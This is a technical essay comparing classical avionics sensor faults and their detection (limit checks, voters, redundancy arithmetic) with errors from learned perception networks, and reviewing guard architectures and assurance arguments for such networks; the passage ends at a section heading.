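# How learned perception errors differ from classical sensor faults

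## Sensor faults, the checks that catch them, and learned perception

A sensor fault occurs when a measuring device departs from its specified behaviour, for example when a pressure probe ices over, a temperature element drifts with age, or a vane jams on its bearing. A learned perception error is a wrong output from a trained neural network whose hardware and code are working as built, such as a camera system reporting an empty runway when an aircraft is standing on it. Both put a wrong value into a control system. Avionics engineers have long experience with sensor faults, and some people argue that a perception network can fly on the same terms, as one more device that may be wrong at any moment and that other equipment has to check. Opponents argue that networks fail in ways the usual checks miss. Judging between these views requires knowing what the usual checks are and what they assume.

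Wrong values matter most in aircraft whose computers act on measurements directly. Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire with the A320 in 1988, according to an Airbus report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (Goupil, 2026). In fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, and the A320's computers also help keep the aircraft within its safe range of speeds and attitudes. To do this, they need measurements such as the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, which small vanes on the fuselage measure. If a wrong vane reading goes undetected, the computers may move the tail in response.

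### The classical faults

Let x(t) be the true value of some quantity at time t and y(t) the sensor's reading. A healthy reading is

y(t) = x(t) + n(t)

where n(t) is noise: small, random, zero on average, and within some known bound. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, defines a fault as a deviation, beyond the permitted amount, of some property of a variable from acceptable behaviour, and sorts faults by timing into abrupt, slowly growing and intermittent ones. Each classical fault replaces the healthy formula with another one from some moment τ onward.

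The traces below come from an imaginary angle-of-attack vane that is read once a second and can show at most 30 degrees. The true angle climbs steadily from 4.0 to 5.0 degrees, and τ occurs at the second reading.

| Condition | Reading after τ | Six readings, in degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | x(t) + n(t) | 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.6, 4.9, 5.0 |
| Bias | x(t) + b + n(t), with b = 2 | 4.1, 4.2, 6.3, 6.6, 6.9, 7.0 |
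| Drift | x(t) + λ(t − τ) + n(t), with λ = 0.5 per second | 4.1, 4.2, 4.8, 5.6, 6.4, 7.0 |
| Stuck value | C, with C = 4.2 | 4.1, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 |
| Spike | x(t) + h·B(t) + n(t), with h = 8 | 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 12.6, 4.9, 5.0 |
| Hard-over | the end of the scale | 4.1, 4.2, 30.0, 30.0, 30.0, 30.0 |

In the spike formula, B(t) equals 1 with some small probability at each reading and 0 otherwise. This version comes from Liljenzin's 2024 thesis, *Characterization & Anomaly Detection in Radio Sensors*, written with the telecoms firm Ericsson. The formulas for bias and drift match those Balaban, Saxena and colleagues set out for NASA in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*. They also list scaling (the reading is the true value times a wrong factor), pure noise, complete loss of signal, and intermittent versions of all the other faults, which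 they rate the hardest to track.

Fault names are less settled than the formulas, and Balaban and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed classification. For example, Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, use "hard-over" for output above the maximum threshold, the sense used here, while Liljenzin uses it for a constant offset. Liljenzin also distinguishes a reading stuck at a preset value from one frozen at whatever value it had when the fault occurred.

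Each formula describes the effect of a physical event. Balaban and colleagues list several causes: a corroded thermocouple junction can produce a bias, long exposure to heat can make a resistance thermometer drift by several degrees a year, and a cracked piezoelectric crystal scales its output down. Stuck readings are still a problem on airliners. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* reports that in August 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed that operators of certain older Boeing 737s fit heaters to their angle-of-attack sensors, because the vanes can freeze and disturb the stall warning. The proposal followed false stall warnings on MD-90 aircraft, which use related hardware, as they accelerated to cruise speed at the top of the climb.

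### The checks

Five simple tests catch most sensor faults. A range limit rejects any reading outside the physically plausible interval. A rate limit rejects a reading that has changed too much since the last one. A frozen-value test flags a reading that has stopped changing, since a live sensor nearly always shows some noise. A cross-channel test compares the reading with that of another sensor measuring the same thing. A persistence counter counts consecutive failures of the other tests to distinguish a brief glitch from a broken sensor.

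Applied to the traces above, with a range of −10 to 25 degrees, a rate limit of 1 degree per second, a frozen-value test that trips on four identical readings, and a comparison that trips when the vane differs by more than 1 degree from a healthy neighbour, the tests give this result:

| Fault | Range limit | Rate limit | Frozen-value test | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | passes | trips once, at reading 3 | passes | trips from reading 3 |
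| Drift | passes | passes | passes | trips from reading 5 |
| Stuck value | passes | passes | trips at reading 5 | passes so far |
| Spike | passes | trips at readings 4 and 5 | passes | trips at reading 4 |
| Hard-over | trips from reading 3 | trips once, at reading 3 | trips at reading 6 | trips from reading 3 |

The range limit catches only the crudest fault. The rate limit catches the jump when a bias begins but misses the bias a second later, because the biased reading then changes as smoothly as a healthy one. Every check that uses only one sensor misses drift. Isermann describes limit checks in general as simple and reliable, but says they react only to a large sudden fault or a long-lasting gradual one.

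The frozen-value test looks for exact repetition, so it misses a vane that has jammed mechanically while its electronics still produce noise in the last digit. Balaban and colleagues are therefore right to model a stuck sensor's reading as a constant plus noise. Comparison catches the jammed vane, but only once the true angle has moved away from the stuck one.

That delay caused trouble on the Space Shuttle. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* explains that the rate gyros, which measure rotation, normally read close to zero in orbit. A gyro that failed and read zero therefore agreed with the working ones, and even four-fold redundancy could not expose it. If two gyros failed this way, the logic could later reject two working ones. The first remedy stopped these wrongful rejections but made the system switch between signals so often that it added noise to the flight control and burned extra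 thruster fuel. NASA describes the final solution as immensely more complex than the simple original scheme.

Choosing thresholds was also hard, because tight limits raise false alarms and loose ones miss faults. Shuttle engineers allowed each parameter to stray by up to three standard deviations (3σ) from normal. They allowed two compared readings to differ by up to √2 × 3σ, because the difference between two independent noisy readings has twice the variance of either. In most cases they had to calculate σ on paper because they lacked test data.

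The persistence counter exists largely because of this trade-off. With normally distributed noise, about 0.27 per cent of healthy readings fall outside 3σ, so a sensor read 25 times a second would trip its limit about every 15 seconds. Requiring three failures in a row reduces the chance per reading to about 2 in 100 million, or one false alarm in just over 500 hours. This calculation holds only if the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the next.

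Engineers can also compare a reading with a prediction. Jombo and colleagues describe the general method, which is to run a mathematical model alongside the real system and monitor the difference between their outputs. This difference, called the residual, should stay near zero. In a simpler version, the prediction is a rule about how a sensor should behave in a given phase of flight. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust*, Boeing's newer angle-of-attack system for the 737 MAX includes software that checks whether the vanes respond when the aircraft pitches up on take-off. If a vane does not respond, the system treats it as faulty and can withhold its data or substitute a default value.

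### Three sensors and a voter

When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third sensor makes it possible to take a vote. *Fault Detection and Isolation for Redundant Aircraft Sensors* describes the usual arrangement in flight control, in which the computer generally receives three redundant measurements and selects a single value to pass to the control loop.

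Suppose three vanes read 4.1, 4.3 and 12.0 degrees. A middle-of-three voter outputs the middle reading, 4.3. An average would have given 6.8, more than two degrees off. The size of the bad vane's error barely affects the middle value. If that vane had read 30 degrees, the output would still be 4.3, and if it had read −10, the output would be 4.1.

The voter has now protected the control loop for one cycle. To remove the bad vane permanently, the logic compares the readings in pairs. The first two differ by 0.2 degrees, while the third differs from them by 7.9 and 7.7 degrees. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (AP, Babu and John, 2025), which presents an avionics design with a machine-checked proof of correctness, derives the threshold for these comparisons. If a healthy sensor can be wrong by at most δ, two healthy sensors can differ by at most 2δ, so if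 they differ by more, at least one of them is faulty. With δ = 0.5 degrees the threshold is 1 degree, and the third vane fails against both of the others. A counter for that vane goes up by one in each cycle where this happens and returns to zero if the vane recovers. When the counter reaches a preset limit, the voter permanently isolates the vane.

When two vanes remained, the Shuttle rule was to average them, which here gives 4.2. Voting cannot identify the faulty vane if the two later disagree, so the Shuttle logic then relied on each unit's built-in self-test.

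Even with all the units running, comparing their readings can miss a fault. AP and colleagues prove that a sensor can be wrong by 3δ without being detected. For example, with δ again at 0.5 degrees, two vanes might read 4.5 degrees and the third 5.5. No pair differs by more than 1 degree, so the check doesn't flag a fault. All three vanes are healthy if the true angle is 5.0 degrees, but the third is off by 1.5 degrees if the true angle is 4.0. No algorithm can distinguish these cases from the three readings alone.

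Their proofs also depend on a stated assumption about how many sensors can fail in the same cycle. If that assumption is wrong, the voter can reject a good sensor. For example, if the vanes read 4.1, 12.0 and 12.1 and only the first is correct, the middle value is 12.0, and the pairwise comparison rejects the only good vane. As Military & Aerospace Electronics notes, agreement does not make a measurement correct. EASA, the European regulator, describes current certified practice as mainly consistency tests, cross-checks, built-in tests and inspection, and cites recent incidents in which one cause corrupted two or more air data values and these checks did not detect it.

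### The arithmetic of redundancy

The case for three sensors is based on failure rates. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that the rules for transport aircraft class a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. The rules also require that no single failure can cause it, however rare that failure is.

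The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from the British authorities certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure therefore applies to each condition and not to the whole aircraft, which people often overlook when they casually cite "one in a billion".

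No ordinary sensor comes close to that target on its own. Suppose a vane fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a wrong angle of attack could destroy the aircraft, one vane would miss the target by a factor of ten thousand. With three vanes and a voter, the voter's output is wrong only if two vanes fail on the same flight. For a one-hour flight, the chance that two particular vanes both fail is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. There are three possible pairs, so the total is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the target. For a flight of T hours, the rate per hour is about 3λ²T.

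The calculation also assumes that all three vanes were working at take-off, but a failure can go undetected for months. In an FAA example, one component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour during a 2.5-hour flight. Its partner fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and that failure can stay hidden for up to 1,000 hours. The probabilities are 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻³, and their product is 10⁻⁹. The FAA still rejects the design, because it wants the probability of the hidden failure in this kind of pairing to be no more than one in a thousand. Multiplying the small probabilities is therefore legitimate only if checks find the broken unit reasonably soon.

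The figure of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for coincidental failures assumes that the vanes fail independently. If one vane failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all three at once, such as ice or a bad production batch, that adds 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than three hundred times the coincidental rate, and a fourth or fifth vane would not reduce it. To address this, FAA guidance defines a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. Its list of possible common causes includes fluid leaks, fires, and errors in requirements, design and manufacturing.

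Using λ also implicitly assumes that a sensor's chance of failing does not depend on what it is measuring. The FAA tells applicants to use a constant failure rate for each component, the one that holds after early defects have shown up and before wear-out begins. At a constant rate, the chance of failure grows with hours flown.

### What a perception network does

A perception network turns raw sensor data into a list of objects. The input may be a camera image, which is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, or a cloud of points from a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. For each object, the network outputs a box around it, a label, often a position, and a confidence between 0 and 1. For example, it might output "aircraft, in this rectangle of the image, 640 metres ahead, confidence 0.93".

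A perception network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, write it as a composition of layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before. In the simplest design, every unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers and applies a fixed rule to it, typically replacing negative results with zero. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the outputs match human labels on a large set of examples. After that, the weights don't change. Ordinary code then cleans up the network's output, for instance by deleting the lower-scoring of two overlapping boxes.

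Cheng and colleagues name four kinds of output error. The network can miss an object, report one that is not there, mislabel an object (a pedestrian as a car), or get its size wrong. For an aircraft landing or avoiding traffic, size matters mainly because it affects the estimated position. A box drawn too small can make an object seem farther away than it is, so the fourth kind of error becomes a wrong position.

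Aviation has a precedent for such a short list of faults for a complicated device. The FAA's guidance mentions predictive windshear systems, which warn of sudden changes in wind ahead. According to the guidance, their software may be complex, but their potential failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the function. A device's internal complexity does not by itself rule out analysing it by its outward faults.

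The difference is in what brings the faults on. Call everything in front of the camera the scene: the objects, the light, the weather, the distance and the angle of view. The camera turns the scene into an image, the network turns the image into an output, and the error is the gap between that output and the truth. As the weights are fixed, nothing in the chain depends on the age of the unit or on chance, apart from noise in the camera. The error is a function of the scene:

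e = g(scene)

For a position, e is a distance in metres, but for a miss, a false detection or a wrong label, it only indicates that the mistake occurred.

A network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the runway centreline might be off by 0.2 metres under an overcast sky and by 6 metres with a low sun on wet tarmac. Given the same low-sun image again, it will make the same 6-metre error. If a technician replaces the camera and computer but keeps the same weights, the error on that image will remain, and the technician will find no defect in the parts removed.

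In the classical formulas, a bias adds b, a drift adds λ(t − τ), and a spike adds h at random moments. None of these terms depends on the quantity being measured. The error of a stuck value, C − x(t), does depend on it, but follows a known formula. Nobody can write down g for a network with millions of weights, so engineers can only sample it by testing on scenes for which they know the right answer.

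Under this formula, the chance of an error per flight hour depends on how often flights meet the scenes that cause it, so it can differ between two airports with the same equipment. FAA guidance on weather suggests how strict a regulator might be about estimating that frequency. Under that guidance, when an aircraft is designed for a particular condition, such as landing in very low visibility, the safety analysis should usually set the probability of meeting it to 1.

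The equation e = g(scene) implies the same error only for the same image, and a camera in flight never captures exactly the same image twice. Measurement is needed to determine whether a slightly different image gives a slightly different error or a completely different one.

### Four claims to test

People who doubt that a network can count as a sensor usually point to four differences. First, they say, learned errors are systematic and recur under the same conditions, so waiting or averaging will not remove them. Second, the errors are input-dependent, with a size or probability set by the scene, whereas a vane's failure rate depends on hours of use and wear. Third, the errors look plausible, since a wrong bounding box has a sensible size, moves smoothly and carries a high confidence. Fourth, the errors are correlated across units, because three computers with the same weights compute the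 same function, so a voter would have only identical mistakes to choose from.

All four are still claims, and some look weaker when compared with how ordinary sensors fail. A bias is also systematic. Balaban and colleagues list temperature changes as a cause of bias in most of the sensor types they cover, so the errors of conventional devices also depend on their surroundings. Ice can freeze several vanes on the same climb. A drifting sensor can also give wrong readings that look very plausible.

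An experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows how a plausibility check can miss errors in learned perception. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of these, the networks output a digit with a stated probability between 0.95 and 1. A range limit on that probability would have passed every one. But clothing is a far stranger input for a digit reader than a wet runway is for a landing system, and a plausibility check could examine more than the confidence score.

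## The case for treating a learned detector as an untrusted sensor

Flight control systems have always relied on devices that can fail. A voter, for example, can reject a bad angle-of-attack vane without information about why it failed. Supporters of the untrusted-sensor view would treat a perception network the same way. They accept that a network will sometimes make confident, repeatable errors, but argue that an aircraft can tolerate them if a simpler device limits the consequences. In its 2020 slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace concedes that a learned component "may still contain surprises" but holds that the architecture around it will keep them from affecting safety.

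### Guarding the aircraft instead of the network

The idea is older than today's neural networks. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces it to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, highly assured controller protects a more capable one that engineers trust less. ASTM turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017, and the current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021).

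The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function. It can be any hardware or software that has not gone through aviation's accepted design assurance, and the standard's examples include machine learning. Four conventionally assured parts surround it. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency before the other parts can use it. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function, or both. A switch determines which function's commands reach the aircraft, and a recovery function supplies safe commands when the monitor finds a problem.

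Suppose a survey drone uses a neural network to follow a pipeline in camera images, and may fly only inside a virtual boundary called a geofence. The network mistakes a road for the pipeline and steers the drone towards a village at 20 metres per second. The monitor computes the distance to the fence from the drone's satellite navigation position, without using the camera. The recovery function is a turn at 30 degrees of bank, which at this speed has a radius of 71 metres. Half a second of delay adds 10 metres and the allowance for position error adds 5, so the monitor has to trigger the turn 86 metres from the fence.

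None of these numbers describes the network. Even if the network in every drone of the fleet made the same mistake with 0.99 confidence each time it passed that road, the guard would still turn every drone back. The sceptics' four objections don't apply to the guard for this hazard, because it doesn't rely on the error being temporary, on a check of whether the output looks plausible, or on a vote among identical networks.

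Nagarajan and colleagues, some of whom worked on the revision of the standard, describe a real implementation at the German Aerospace Center. Its cargo drone project uses the architecture to enforce a geofence, ending the flight after a violation so that the aircraft cannot continue over a populated area. ASTM's 2017 edition said that repeated recoveries in one mission might indicate that the complex function was not working properly.

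The architecture also moves the burden of proof onto the guard. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if the complex function is critical enough to require the highest level of development assurance, the guard's components must meet that level instead. Designers must also show that at every operating point of the complex function, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing at some point, they must build it or forbid operation there.

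NASA has built such a guard for small drones. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes a unit that works independently of the autopilot and enforces boundaries, speed limits and altitude limits set before flight. The trade site Dronebelow reports that the unit has its own satellite navigation receiver, so a wrong position from the drone's receiver cannot affect both the autopilot and the guard. Young, Dill and colleagues (2017) tested the unit in simulation and in flight on several types of vehicle.

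A guard can also work on a fast and highly manoeuvrable aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted one to a modified F-16 fighter. While the aircraft flies, their software keeps simulating a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and finds the smallest margin along the way:

m(x) = min h(φ(θ, x)), for θ between 0 and T

Here x is the aircraft's present state, φ(θ, x) is the state it would reach after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and h is the margin to the limit, which is negative when the limit is exceeded. The manoeuvre must also end, after T seconds, in a state from which the aircraft can stay safe indefinitely. As the margin shrinks, the software blends more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the guard enforced geofences, altitude limits and g limits, even when the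 pilot deliberately tried to break them. The pilot was human, and the designers also intend the guard for AI controllers, but the difference hardly matters because the guard receives only commands and the aircraft's state. However, every limit in these tests concerned the aircraft's own motion, which conventional instruments can measure.

### Guards that have to see

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider cases where conventional instruments are not enough. Their "dependability" perspective requires near-complete understanding of every component on which safety depends. They consider this infeasible for a trained network, so they trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems. People who take what they call the "trustworthiness" perspective try to gain confidence in the network itself through training, analysis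 and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two and work near the dependability end.

One reason to treat a learned detector as an untrusted sensor is that testing alone can establish little about its reliability. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a test would have to last about 115,000 years. A conventional guard needs much less testing because engineers can first examine its requirements and code. If this leaves them 95 per cent confident that the guard has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. In that case, 10,000 hours of testing without failure would support the first 100,000 hours of service.

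This reasoning applies only to a guard that engineers can understand. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call a system assuredly guarded if its guard uses no machine learning for perception or action, as in a geofenced drone. They call it unassuredly guarded if the guard depends on machine learning, usually for perception, as in a self-driving car whose guard uses learned perception of other road users to check each planned action.

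An aircraft landing by camera needs both kinds of guard. To catch a drift away from the approach path, a guard can compare the position from conventional navigation with the published path. To prevent a landing on a stationary truck, a guard has to detect the truck. Of the two parts of ASTM's coverage rule, recovery is easier here because an aircraft on approach can usually climb away. It is harder to find a monitor that can detect when the network has missed something.

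Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements. "World model" here means the system's running description of its surroundings.

| Guard | Where it gets its world model | Their verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional backup | Its own conventional sensing | Assured |
| Check on planned actions | The same learned model as the main system | Not assurable |
| Check on planned actions | A second, different learned model | Not assurable |
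| Check on planned actions | One model built jointly by different learned systems | Weakly assurable |
| The previous row plus a conventional backup | Both | Assured by the backup |

The second row fails because a pedestrian the network misses is absent from the model, so even a perfectly programmed guard will approve a path straight through her. A second network does not fix the problem in the third row, because when the two models differ, the guard's may be the wrong one. Even in the fourth row, combining different systems earns little credit because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, nobody can feasibly prove that they fail independently.

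That leaves a conventional backup, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking in a car, but this is crude. The main system might correctly identify a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the backup detects only an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard. Its coverage is also incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current automatic braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

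Their answer comes from nuclear power stations, where a limitation system acts before conditions become bad enough to trigger the emergency shutdown. In the car, a second learned system focused on safety would detect the box early and change lanes. If it failed, the backup would still brake. The learned layer then only has to make the backup's crude interventions rare, which is a much weaker requirement than making the car safe. They also suggest several backups, each specialised for narrow conditions such as dense traffic or open highway, with an assured detector to select among them. This division of labour is sensible, but it still needs a conventional device that can detect the hazard in time, and designers would have to identify such a device for a hazard like a truck on a runway.

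### Checking perception against a prediction

In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) accept simple independent guards for last-second protection but worry about how these interact with the main system. For example, a car might swing wide to give a cyclist room, and a lane-keeping guard might steer it back towards the cyclist. A guard that evaluates the whole plan needs a world model nearly as good as the main system's. The main system could also use any conventional software able to build such a model, and if only machine learning can build it, the guard is no easier to trust than the main system.

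One proposal is to let the guard share the learned model, or use a similar one, and check that model continuously. The model must be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the model is also safe in the world, but it can be inaccurate in other ways. For example, it can represent a parked van as too wide, but it can't omit the van.

Most perception systems work from the bottom up, interpreting each new image and then updating their model of the surroundings. Jha and colleagues reverse this order, using a scheme known in neuroscience as predictive processing. Suppose the model contains a van 40 metres ahead in the right-hand lane. Before the next camera frame arrives, the model predicts what the object detector should report, including the van's position and type. The detector interprets the frame, using the prediction as a hint about where to look, and returns the difference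 between its result and the prediction. If the difference is small, the system adjusts the model slightly and repeats the process. If it is large, the system treats it as a "surprise", which can mean a fault in the sensor or its interpretation, a flaw in the model, or a real change in the world, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

The authors compare this loop to a Kalman filter, a standard method in navigation for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the quantity, compares the prediction with a measurement, and moves part of the way towards the measurement:

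new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

For a single quantity measured directly, the Kalman gain is K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the measurement's error. If a van's predicted distance is 40 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the detector reports 42 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, then K is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 40.4 metres. The residual, which is the reported distance minus the predicted one, can also be used to check for faults. Its standard deviation should be √5, or about 2.2 metres, which puts a three-sigma limit at 6.7 metres. A report of 42 metres passes this check, but a report of 55 metres exceeds the limit. RAIM, the satellite navigation integrity test that researchers have also applied to runway images, uses residuals too.

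An ordinary Kalman filter handles continuous quantities such as distance and speed. Jha and colleagues want to extend it to an object's type and intentions. When it is unclear whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian, the system can keep both hypotheses from frame to frame. Bicycles mostly travel along the road and pedestrians across it, so the two hypotheses predict different positions in the next frame, and the system gives more weight to the one with the smaller error. They found that the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 lacked this memory.

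A surprise goes to a second, slower level of the system, which can reason about its cause. This level can adjust the sensors, for instance by ignoring a camera for a few frames. It can also adjust the model or change the car's situation, perhaps by moving into the shade of a truck when the sun is dazzling the cameras. If the van has a bicycle painted on its rear doors, the detector may relabel the van as a bicycle at close range. The second level can use general knowledge to reject the new label, because bicycles are not allowed on the freeway.

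The best argument for the scheme is that it can expose some objects the detector misses. Jha and colleagues cite a 2020 crash in Taiwan involving a Tesla and an overturned truck. A detector that fails to recognise such a truck may still have been tracking the vehicles beyond it. When the truck hides them, their disappearance contradicts the prediction, so the second level can infer that something is in the way. No range limit or confidence threshold on the detector's output would reveal the missed object.

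The 2020 paper contained no mathematics and no case study. Two years later, Jha, Roy, Cobb and two co-authors supplied a partial test in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, for which they built a two-layer monitor. The first layer measures how far the network's internal features for an image, and the apparent basis for its answer, are from those typical of the chosen class. The second layer is another neural network, which checks whether each object fits with the others in the scene.

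The test of the second layer used 106,060 pictures of familiar objects in odd surroundings. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen odd example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The full second layer scored 0.980, and a version without the objects' context scored 0.589. Using low confidence as the warning sign scored 0.043, far worse than guessing. Taken literally, this means that confidence was nearly always higher for the misplaced objects. Using high confidence as the warning sign would therefore have scored 0.957, so the gap between 0.043 and 0.980 overstates how much information the context added.

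The first layer had to separate familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. When it was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, it rejected 84 to 98 per cent of unfamiliar ones, depending on the networks and datasets. An older distance-based method did better in two of the five comparisons. The layer would also wrongly flag one familiar image in twenty, which would be a heavy burden in flight, where a camera running at 25 frames per second would produce more than one false alarm a second.

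These results support the idea that context can reveal errors even when a detector's confidence is high. But Roy and colleagues used still images and tested the layers separately, so they did not test the central loop of the 2020 design, in which a model predicts the next frame and learns from its error.

### Blind to red cars

Jha and colleagues themselves identify the main weakness of the loop. If the perception system cannot see red cars, the world model contains none, so it predicts that the sensors will report none, and the next frame confirms the prediction. The prediction error stays small until the collision. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example of white trucks against clouds.

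Wrong positions can go undetected in the same way. Jha and colleagues give the example of a sensor that places every object 10 feet too far to the left, which is a bias in the classical sense. A model built from the sensor's reports has the same offset, so its prediction for the next frame matches the sensor's next report and the residual is zero. Detecting the error requires a source without that offset.

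Jha and colleagues therefore divide perception faults into two classes. Local faults are confined in space and time, like a label that flips for a few frames. The system can tolerate these by relying on other sensors, or by freezing or extrapolating the affected values, since the world rarely changes much in a fraction of a second. Systemic faults cover a significant region of the possible inputs and last for significant periods. The loop does not protect against these, and Jha and colleagues say developers must exclude or eliminate them before the system enters service. In a later talk under the same title, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) state explicitly that prediction checking verifies the model only if faults of interpretation are independent, rare and localised.

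Jha and colleagues propose using simulation to find systemic faults. Developers build an artificial world, render it as sensor data, run the perception system on it, and compare the resulting model with the original world. The comparison reveals any red car that is in one but not the other. Jha and colleagues think a few million simulated miles, with some rain and fog, could give reasonable assurance. Researchers have estimated that proving a car safe by driving alone would take far more, from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles. The simulation needs fewer because it looks only for broad failures, not rare ones. Rushby (2021), in *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy*, adds a possible run-time defence in which two deliberately different systems periodically swap world models. If only one system can detect red cars, the other will receive a model that contains them and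 will then predict red cars that its own sensors fail to report.

Simulation can find such a fault only if the network reacts to a rendered red car as it would to a real one. Smaller blind spots also take more simulated encounters to find. If one car in twenty is red, a hundred encounters have a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one red car. If the blind spot covers one encounter in a million, it takes about three million encounters to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. A network that misses white aircraft on snow-covered runways at dusk might have a blind spot that small. It could easily pass the simulated tests, and if those conditions occurred in service, the error could last for the whole approach, much too long for the system to tolerate as a local fault.

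## The case for treating a learned error as a design defect

A blind spot for white aircraft on snow would be in the network before its first flight. Even Jha and colleagues, who want to check perception in flight, accept that developers have to remove such persistent errors before the system enters service. The design-defect view extends this to learned perception errors in general, holding that they are flaws the developers built in, like mistakes in a program, and should be handled mainly during development.

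The best argument for treating a learned error as a design defect is that aviation already treats other software errors this way. A safety analysis gives a vane a failure rate per hour but gives none to a coding mistake, because code does not wear out. Authorities instead require a stricter development process for software whose errors could have worse consequences. A perception network is also software, so it is hard to see why a bad set of weights should count as a random failure when a bad line of code does not. Conventional design defects do reach service. In 2008, a flaw in an Airbus A330's flight control algorithm let false angle-of-attack spikes pitch the aircraft down, and the remedy was a better algorithm.

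### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms that make the argument more precise. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. It is dormant until it causes an error, and then it is active.

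In these terms, a "learned perception error" is a failure of the network, caused by an earlier fault. Suppose the training set contains too few white aircraft on snow, and training produces weights that barely respond to them. Those weights are the fault, which can lie dormant for years. When a white aircraft is standing on a snowy runway, the values inside the network that should rise in response stay low, which is the error, and the network reports a clear runway, which is the failure. Avižienis and colleagues would classify this as a content failure (the report arrives on time but is wrong) that is unsignalled (no warning comes with it) and consistent (every system that uses the report gets the same wrong answer).

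"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" sorts faults by eight criteria, such as whether the fault arises in development or in use, and whether it lies inside or outside the system. It identifies 31 of the 256 possible combinations as likely and groups them into three overlapping classes (physical, development and interaction faults). The same false report of a clear runway could come from a fault in any of these classes.

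| What led to the report | Class | What a bench test of the unit shows | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A memory chip wore out | Physical | A defect in this unit | Replace the unit |
| The training set had too few white aircraft on snow | Development | No defect | Retrain the network and update every unit |
| The crew used the system in fog, which its makers had excluded | Interaction | No defect | Prevent such use |

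Avižienis and colleagues describe a typical programming flaw as developmental, internal, human-made, nonmalicious, nondeliberate and permanent. A blind spot in a model's weights fits all of these terms except, perhaps, "nondeliberate". Avižienis and colleagues count a fault as deliberate if it results from a bad decision, typically a trade-off made for performance or cost reasons. A team that ships a detector knowing that it misses one aircraft in ten thousand may have made such a decision.

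The classes overlap because an outside influence usually needs a weakness to act on. Ice can jam a vane only if the heating is inadequate, so a classical sensor fault can stem partly from a design defect. Hardware also has development faults. Chip makers keep finding design mistakes after production starts, and they publish them as "errata" for as long as the processor is in use. Engineers can build dependable systems on these chips because they can read the errata and work around each one. A design defect is therefore not automatically a reason to keep a component out of service, but this workaround isn't available for a perception network because nobody can write its list of errata.

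### Sorting the inputs

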